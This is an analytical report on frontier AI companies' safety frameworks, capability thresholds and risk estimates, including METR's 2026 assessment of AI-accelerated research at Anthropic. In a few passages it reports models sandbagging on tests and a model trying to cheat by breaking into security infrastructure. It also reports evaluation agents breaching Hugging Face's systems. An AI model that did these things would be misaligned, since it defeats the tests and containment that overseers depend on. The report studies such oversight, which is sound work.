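In their safety frameworks, AI companies describe abilities that would make a model dangerous and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them. They seldom publish a probability that their models will cause a disaster. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks. They could define these by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways, and most chose capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

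### From a threat to a decision

The policies follow a chain of five steps. This is the chain for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Step | What OpenAI has set out |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Terrorists use a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon |
| Capability threshold | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making one, compared with the tools of 2021 |
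| Test | Automated tests covering five stages from idea to release, then studies by experts if the results are unclear |
| Safeguards | Security controls, and protection against misuse before outside release |
| Decision | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, and OpenAI's leadership decides |

OpenAI also has thresholds for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In each area, "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" means that it could create an unprecedented danger. A High model needs safeguards against severe harm before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI removed two lower levels, "low" and "medium", because they had not affected its decisions.

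Since OpenAI describes the thresholds in words, a test can only approximate them. For each automated test, the company chooses in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached the threshold. The advisory group then weighs the scores against other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. Two reviewers could therefore look at the same scores and reach different conclusions.

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but doesn't say what probability would be low enough, so its risk threshold specifies only severity.

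This version, from April 2025, is the latest that OpenAI has published. In May 2026 the company called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

### The first Critical model

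GPT-6 Astra was the first model to go through the whole chain at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had them.

A model can meet the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking that test, Astra also found and exploited two unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Whether this amounts to "many" systems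 is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements and continued some smaller-scale work. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the broad release on 3 September.

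OpenAI therefore went from "cannot rule out" to release in less than four weeks. It added safeguards, as expected at the Critical level, but did not delay the release for long.

### Google DeepMind's two kinds of level

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version in under two years, according to the list in the company's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Its Critical Capability Levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research. The company sets these levels by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

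The company also sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, staff assess how close it is to that level and plan a response. If they judge that the model is still far from the level and its risks are acceptable, they may change the alert threshold instead. Changing it is sensible if the alert came too early, but it also gives the company a way to postpone burdensome measures.

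Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable if the model hasn't reached any of the capability levels. It reasons that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This approach infers risk directly from a stage, and the inference is only as reliable as the list of threats and the tests.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) defined its critical levels more precisely to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. In April 2026, it added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" to catch significant risks that appear before a critical level is reached. This suggests that a single threshold was too coarse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports the new levels but criticizes the company for still relying on internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

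### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were the best-known stage scale for AI risk. The company introduced them in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 and modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

| Level | Original meaning |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program |
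| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help beyond a search engine |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined |

Each level came with its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It also promised to define ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model. Leaving the top of the scale open was reasonable when nobody knew what more advanced models would be like, but it meant that readers couldn't tell from the number of remaining levels how close a catastrophe was.

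A single level per model was also awkward, because a model might be dangerous in biology but not at autonomous work. In 2024 Anthropic changed the scheme so that the levels described sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when each set was required.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold. It had not determined that the model had done so. The ASL-3 level therefore described Anthropic's precautions, and readers could not infer from it that the model had the dangerous ability.

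Anthropic dropped the escalating tiers and its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. It kept some capability thresholds, including one for AI-accelerated research.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies should begin with the harm they want to prevent. Other industries already do this. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. A risk threshold for AI might similarly limit how much a model adds to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

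Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. They can also express different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. A company that sets its biology and cybersecurity thresholds by capability alone may accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing.

Capability thresholds are easier to evaluate than risk thresholds because a company can test what its model can do. To estimate risk, the company also has to know about attackers and defences, but there are few past incidents to learn from, and governments hold much of the intelligence about who might misuse the model.

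Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models how an ability could lead to harm and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would be too high without safeguards. Staff would mostly rely on the capability threshold for daily decisions.

A simple model shows how this could work. Let *N* be the number of groups that attempt an attack each year, *a* the share that get useful access to the model, and *d* the amount by which the model raises each group's chance of success. The expected number of extra attacks per year is

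$$N \times a \times d.$$

Suppose the limit is 0.001 extra attacks a year, ten groups try, and half get access. The highest acceptable *d* is then 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points. The capability threshold is the level of ability that raises an attacker's chance of success by this much, and the company looks for a test that indicates when a model has reached it.

The calculation makes the assumptions easier to check, but it doesn't make them reliable or show what the limit should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. For these reasons, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

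The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, defends capability thresholds on the grounds that reliable risk estimates are not yet available. This is a good argument against letting a small gap between an estimate and a limit decide whether a model is halted or released, but a weaker one for publishing no estimate at all. A company that sets a capability threshold has already accepted some level of risk below it, and a rough estimate of that risk would let outsiders question the choice.

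### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

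| Area | Median company | Best practice from every company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Outsiders therefore can't use them to predict what a company will do or to show afterwards that it broke its promise.

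Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and judged only whether each commitment was present, not how good it was. The researchers, at the nonprofit SaferAI, took their criteria from an earlier framework that three of them had helped to write, so the criteria weren't neutral. The scores also predate version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's removal of its tiers.

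The top score in risk analysis was lower than in any other category, which fits the Forum's view that nobody can yet do it well. But immature science can't explain the low governance scores, since other companies in the group already had much better practices. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and auditors don't need an estimate of catastrophic risk to check whether a company followed its own procedure.

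### What a capability level leaves out

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that capability thresholds mostly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect the attackers and the setting, which affect how likely it is. In the simple model above, a company's tests measure only *d*. If 100 groups attempt an attack instead of ten, the risk is ten times as high, even though the AI model and its test scores are the same.

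Thresholds that neglect factors such as attackers' access and the state of defences can be too strict as well as too lax. If no attacker can get access to a model, or if defences have improved, a dangerous ability may add little risk. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that capability tests are badly suited to some harms that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

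Companies consider context mostly after a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's advisory group then looks at how harm could occur in the proposed release, how well the safeguards work, and which similar models are already available. Google DeepMind also considers how often related incidents have happened. This answers the objection for models above the threshold, but those below it may get no such review, even if the number of attackers has grown since the company set the threshold.

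OpenAI's own results show that a model's capability can be a poor guide to its risk. Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only at the High level. But in a test of attempts to get round the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests and Sol refused 59%, so about 8.5% got through to Astra and 41% to Sol. If the tests reflected real misuse, each successful request to Astra would have to cause almost five times as much harm for the two models to cause the same total harm.

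The two models also behaved differently without an attacker. In tests where a model could cheat by breaking into the surrounding security infrastructure, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time when OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried.

OpenAI designed those tests after agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used an unreleased OpenAI model, not Astra, so OpenAI had not designated the model Critical. The breach shows that a model can cause real damage without reaching the top level. But it was far smaller than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so it doesn't show that the Critical threshold was in the wrong place.

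### Is "not reached" too confident?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, argues that the frameworks reflect unwarranted confidence that companies will notice a dangerous ability in time and have adequate safeguards ready. In 2024 Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI researchers, argued that tests can show a model has at least a certain ability but can't establish that it has no more. Users may later find better tools or prompts, and a model may deliberately perform worse when it recognises a test.

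OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and gives it the best tools available. If a model may be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI plans either to overcome this or to assume a cautious upper bound on its abilities. Google DeepMind also intends its alert thresholds to leave a margin for error.

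These measures help, but a verdict of "not reached" still hides how much doubt remains. Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that a model has a dangerous ability, and the tests detect it in 80% of the models that have it. If the tests never raise a false alarm, a model that passes still has the ability with probability

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8} \approx 5\%.$$

If the tests detect only half of such models, the figure is 11%. Both models would get the same "not reached" on their model cards. Companies could publish the probability alongside the verdict, although they would have to guess the detection rate for abilities that no model has yet shown.

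Under the stricter rule, which Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI used at first for Astra, a company acts when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. This reduces the danger of false reassurance, but it means companies will sometimes apply expensive safeguards to models that don't need them.

### The incentive not to declare a crossing

A company has a reason not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers costly measures. The company would pay for the safeguards and lose sales during a delay, while much of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people.

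Suppose safeguards cost a company $1 billion and would prevent the losses from releasing a model that has crossed the threshold. Without them, the company can expect to lose $5 billion from such a release through lawsuits and lost customers, and society as a whole can expect to lose $50 billion. The company then gains by declaring a crossing only if it thinks the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 20%, while society gains from the safeguards if that probability is above 2%.

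Even without lying, staff can influence whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold. They can ask for another test, decide that a test was flawed, or read a word such as "meaningful" more strictly. The company that built the model also usually decides who reviews the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

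OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold even though its response was burdensome, which is evidence against the simplest version of the worry. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development, although the threshold's effects are hard to separate from those of the Hugging Face breach, which led to a two-week pause in some training.

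One declaration can't show that companies usually resist the pressure. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the breach, so staying silent may also have hurt the company, and calling a model exceptionally powerful can attract customers. No public list exists of the threshold crossings that companies failed to declare.

The pressure can also shift to the later judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient. A company may readily declare that a model has crossed a threshold if it can then make that judgement itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the 2025 version on this point, because OpenAI generally didn't state how much assurance its safeguards had to provide.

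OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind may likewise count a release as adding little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already available.

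Each such judgment can be correct while the total risk keeps rising. If the yearly chance of a severe attack starts at 1% and each of five releases adds half a percentage point, every company can call its own contribution small, but the chance reaches 3.5%. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such moving baselines could hide a gradual rise in risk across the industry.

Legal penalties may not change the incentive much. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large AI developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. That is little compared with the cost of delaying a major model. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, because precise ones are easier to break.

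### Would published probabilities escape the pressure?

If a company had to stop whenever its risk estimate exceeded 1%, it would have an incentive to estimate 0.9%. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the answer they want. The resulting estimate might look more scientific than a verdict that a capability threshold was "not reached", but be just as biased.

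Probabilities would be easier to manipulate in one respect. An outside evaluator with access to a model can repeat a capability test and show that the company's result was wrong, but nobody can check a company's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe this way, because catastrophes are too rare.

Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into steps and asking different people about each one, so that no single assessor controls the result. For a biological attack, the steps could be the five stages that OpenAI tests. This works if the assessors' errors are independent. But if all five assessors know that the company wants a low number and each lowers their estimate by 20%, the product of their estimates falls by about two thirds ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The assessors would therefore also have to be independent of the company.

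Published probabilities would still have two advantages. First, outsiders could see when a company changed its standard. A company can reinterpret "sufficiently minimize" without changing the text, but if it raised the risk it will accept from 0.1% to 1%, the standard would be visibly ten times weaker.

The other advantage is that outsiders could score the companies' forecasts of smaller and more frequent harms, as they can with the expert panel's cybercrime forecasts. Suppose twelve companies each gave a 5% chance per year that one of their models would break into another organisation's systems. Over two years, outsiders should expect about one company-year with such a breach. If the forecasts were right and the breaches were independent, the chance of five or more such company-years would be less than 1%, so seeing that many would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low.

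Outside forecasters don't pay for the safeguards, so they have less reason to lower their estimates. But they can't fully avoid the problem if their questions depend on what companies announce. FutureSearch's 31% estimate for Google DeepMind, for example, was the chance of a *reported* threshold crossing. A low estimate could mean that the forecasters expect slow progress or that they expect the company not to report a crossing. A question about a score on an independent evaluator's test wouldn't depend on the company's announcement.

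## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, 2026

METR spent eleven weeks of 2026 studying Anthropic from the inside, then published an estimate, with an error range, of how much the company's progress had sped up. Outsiders can therefore compare Anthropic's verdict on its threshold for AI-accelerated research with a numerical estimate of the same quantity, which they can rarely do for a company's threshold.

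### What counts as crossing the threshold

In October 2024 Anthropic defined the threshold as the ability either to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or to dramatically accelerate AI progress. It split these into separate thresholds in March 2025, and in February 2026 it dropped the AI Safety Levels that went with them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has a single threshold that the company can meet in two ways.

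One way to meet the threshold is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. This is much harder than replacing one beginner.

The other way to meet the threshold depends on the company's pace of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities overall are improving at twice the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, rather than extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The new pace must be twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

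The policy explains doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together they have the same effect as nine times as much computing power. Two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain. In general, a year at *r* times the baseline rate produces a gain of

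$$9^r.$$

A rate of 1.5 gives a 27-fold gain and a rate of 1.9 gives a 65-fold gain.

### The February risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with its conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate.

Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers from surveys like this.

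The more basic objection was that Anthropic had considered full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before then. A model that fails at some part of a junior researcher's job can still make a whole laboratory much faster. A model's inability to replace a researcher was therefore a poor guide to how fast progress might become.

METR accepted the low-risk conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

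### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

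METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline rate. A year at that rate produces only 11 fewer days of normal progress than a year at twice the baseline rate. In the policy's example, the gain would be 76-fold instead of 81-fold.

The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but it would have been just as accurate if the factor had been 1.2, and readers could not tell the two cases apart. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

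In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Those researchers would presumably have put the chance below 50% but well above zero, but the public report gave no such number.

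According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. These verbal ratings don't show whether the estimated chance doubled or grew tenfold.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

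The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results.

| Analysis | Rate compared with the earlier rate |
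|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This judgment is based partly on evidence METR could not publish. AP (2026) summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

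METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, they would account for part of the apparent acceleration.

The main estimate depends on the baseline as much as on the recent data. If the true earlier rate was 10% higher than METR's estimate, the main estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.7. The policy defines its baseline differently, as the pace without significant help from AI, and some of Anthropic's researchers may already have had useful help from AI before October 2025. In that case, the pace without AI would have been slower and the true multiple higher.

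Outsiders can examine only part of this evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Full access would not have settled everything, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

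### Was AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but considers this very uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger part when it began in late 2025.

The policy requires only that AI could plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling in the rate, not all of it, and 80% would easily qualify. Two critics suggested other ways to read the data.

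dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the scores quite well. Mythos is Anthropic's largest family of models. A jump from making a larger model is a single gain, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead, so the two have very different implications for the next year. dprkay accepts METR's case that a jump alone does not explain the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule it out.

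nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, starts from an earlier acceleration at OpenAI. The rate at which its models improved roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI coding agents with that change, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps, then, Anthropic's acceleration was the same effect of reasoning training, arriving a year later.

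This explanation would weaken the case for AI as the cause, and it could also make the threshold harder to meet. If reasoning training alone produced the faster pace, and that pace lasted for three generations of models, it would become the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI, and Anthropic would have to double it. METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are redacted, so outsiders cannot check how well METR answers this objection.

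### Declaring the threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's public position changed several times within two weeks, mostly in the documents it had to file before selling shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one in time, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
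| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, although this was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The last entry comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

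The statement of 9 November is about Mythos 5.2, while the statement of 10 November is mainly about where Anthropic's research is heading. Both can be true because the policy allows the company to meet the threshold by expecting a doubling.

Expectations are worth counting because benchmark scores show faster progress only after researchers have built the better models. A company that waits for several generations of scores will introduce its safeguards late, and Anthropic admits it has previously recognised an acceleration too late.

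Once expectations count, a verdict of "met" is partly a forecast, and Anthropic gave no probability for it. "Expect" could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance. Anthropic also didn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts of how future models would score but couldn't share them because of the redactions. Outsiders therefore can't score this forecast later, whereas they could score a statement such as "70% that the measured rate for 2027 is at least twice the baseline".

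Anthropic declared the threshold met despite the usual incentive not to, but it is less clear what the declaration obliges it to do. Under the policy, the company plans to:

- pursue ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or by AI systems;
- assess its models' alignment systematically; and
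- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them on its own. In the filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

The policy requires an outside review whenever a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and omits important information from the public version. Anthropic as a whole has declared the threshold met, but if it interprets that declaration as covering only future models, the next report might not trigger this rule.

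### What were the chances that the rate had doubled?

METR did not publish a probability that the rate was at least twice the baseline. The calculation below only illustrates how one could derive such a probability from METR's interval, and neither METR nor Anthropic is responsible for it.

A log-normal curve is a reasonable choice for a quantity that multiplies, because its logarithm follows a bell curve. A 95% interval on a bell curve spans 2 × 1.96 standard deviations, so an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 gives

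$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 2.8 - \ln 1.5}{3.92} \approx 0.159.$$

If the curve has its centre at *m*, the chance that the true value is at least 2 is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln 2 - \ln m}{0.159}\right),$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Centring the curve on METR's estimate of 1.9 gives about 37%.

However, 1.9 is not in the middle of the interval. On a logarithmic scale the midpoint is

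$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 2.8} \approx 2.05,$$

and centring the curve there gives about 56%. A lopsided curve that keeps 1.9 as its median and also matches the upper end of the interval gives about 40%. These answers are all fairly close to even odds.

The choice of data matters much more than the shape of the curve. The next table keeps the same width and moves the centre to other estimates, which is a simplification because those estimates would have their own intervals.

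| Centre of the curve | Where it comes from | Chance of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1% |
| 1.63 | dprkay's slope after a jump | 10% |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 37% |
| 2.05 | Midpoint of METR's interval | 56% |

A 95% confidence interval covers random error within one analysis, but not the chance that the analysis itself is the wrong one. Someone who gave equal weight to 1.4 and 1.9 would put the chance at about 19%. METR's unpublished evidence presumably moved its judgment in the other direction, since its overall estimate was about 2.

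A reader told "not crossed" learns which side of the line the company favours, but could reasonably put the chance of crossing anywhere from almost zero to nearly a half. A reader told "about even odds" learns that the evidence does not settle the matter and that a little new data could change the verdict. That reader can also act without choosing between the two curves, as long as extra security is worth its cost at both 37% and 56%.

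The Brier score can measure how much the difference affects forecast accuracy. Stating a probability *p* when the true chance is *q* adds $(p-q)^2$ to the expected score. Suppose one reader takes "not crossed" to mean 0%, while another hears "about even odds" and uses 50%.

| True chance | Added by 0% | Added by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost nothing | 0.24 |
| 37% | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 56% | 0.31 | 0.004 |

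The even-odds reader does much better if METR's main analysis is sound, and much worse if the right comparison is with all developers. A probability is only as good as the model that produced it, but its advantage here is that people who distrust the choice of data can change it and recalculate.

The illustration can't receive a real Brier score because nobody will ever observe the true value directly. A forecast that Anthropic would *declare* the threshold met by the end of 2026 can be scored, and it resolved "yes" on 10 November. But Anthropic based its declaration on an expectation, so that outcome doesn't show that the measured rate had reached twice the baseline.

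### Direct judgments of the speed-up

People who estimated the acceleration directly, without using the threshold, also made mistakes. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That whole range is below METR's 95% interval. Mowshowitz also says that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

Greenblatt may have meant only the part of the speed-up that AI causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's main estimate, AI alone raises the rate to about 1.7 times the baseline, still well above the forecast. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the result is 1.3, at the edge of the forecast. The forecast was probably too low, but the size of the error depends on the same choice of data as the threshold does. Greenblatt's earlier error, about time horizons in 2025, was in the opposite direction.

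Anthropic's published estimates also rose quickly. Six weeks before METR's report, the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. Adding newer internal models raised the figure to about 1.9. Anyone who treated the 1.5 figure as an exact estimate rather than a minimum would have been too low within two months.

Anthropic's staff gave by far the highest number, informally reporting that the company's internal models made them about 12 times as productive. This is more than six times METR's estimate of 1.9, but the staff were estimating how much faster they worked, while METR measured how much faster the models improved.

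*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how both could be right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Researchers mainly improve algorithms, which are only one source of progress. In the policy's example, doubling the overall rate requires an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra gives a range of 2 to 3 times the usual pace of algorithmic progress, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

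Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't supply more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Under that assumption, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

For the policy's example, a labour speed-up of *L* makes overall progress faster by a factor of

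$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{L}}{2}.$$

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Doubling researchers' productivity would therefore raise the overall rate by only about 20%, which is why the policy warns against confusing productivity with the overall rate. A 12-fold speed-up would give a rate of 2.2 times the baseline, close to METR's estimate.

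Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. This raises the labour speed-up needed today to perhaps 10 times, which is close to what the staff reported. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's results and the policy's wording that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The company declared the threshold met four days later.

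The agreement between 10 and 12 only weakly supports the staff's number. Cotra calls the estimate of 10 very uncertain, and the square root comes from a simple model that could easily be wrong. METR had already criticised the February survey, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

Estimating a research speed-up from the amount of code that staff produce also takes assumptions. Kwa, the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, examined this problem. If researchers can't finish their code without doing a fixed amount of other work, such as planning experiments, faster coding can raise their output only up to a limit. Someone who used to spend half of each week on that other work could at most double their code output, even if writing code took no time. A larger increase would mean that the other work had also become faster, or that staff were producing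 more code for each useful result. These possibilities imply very different research speed-ups, and Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions behind the analysis.

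## Misuse risk models that attach probabilities to capability levels

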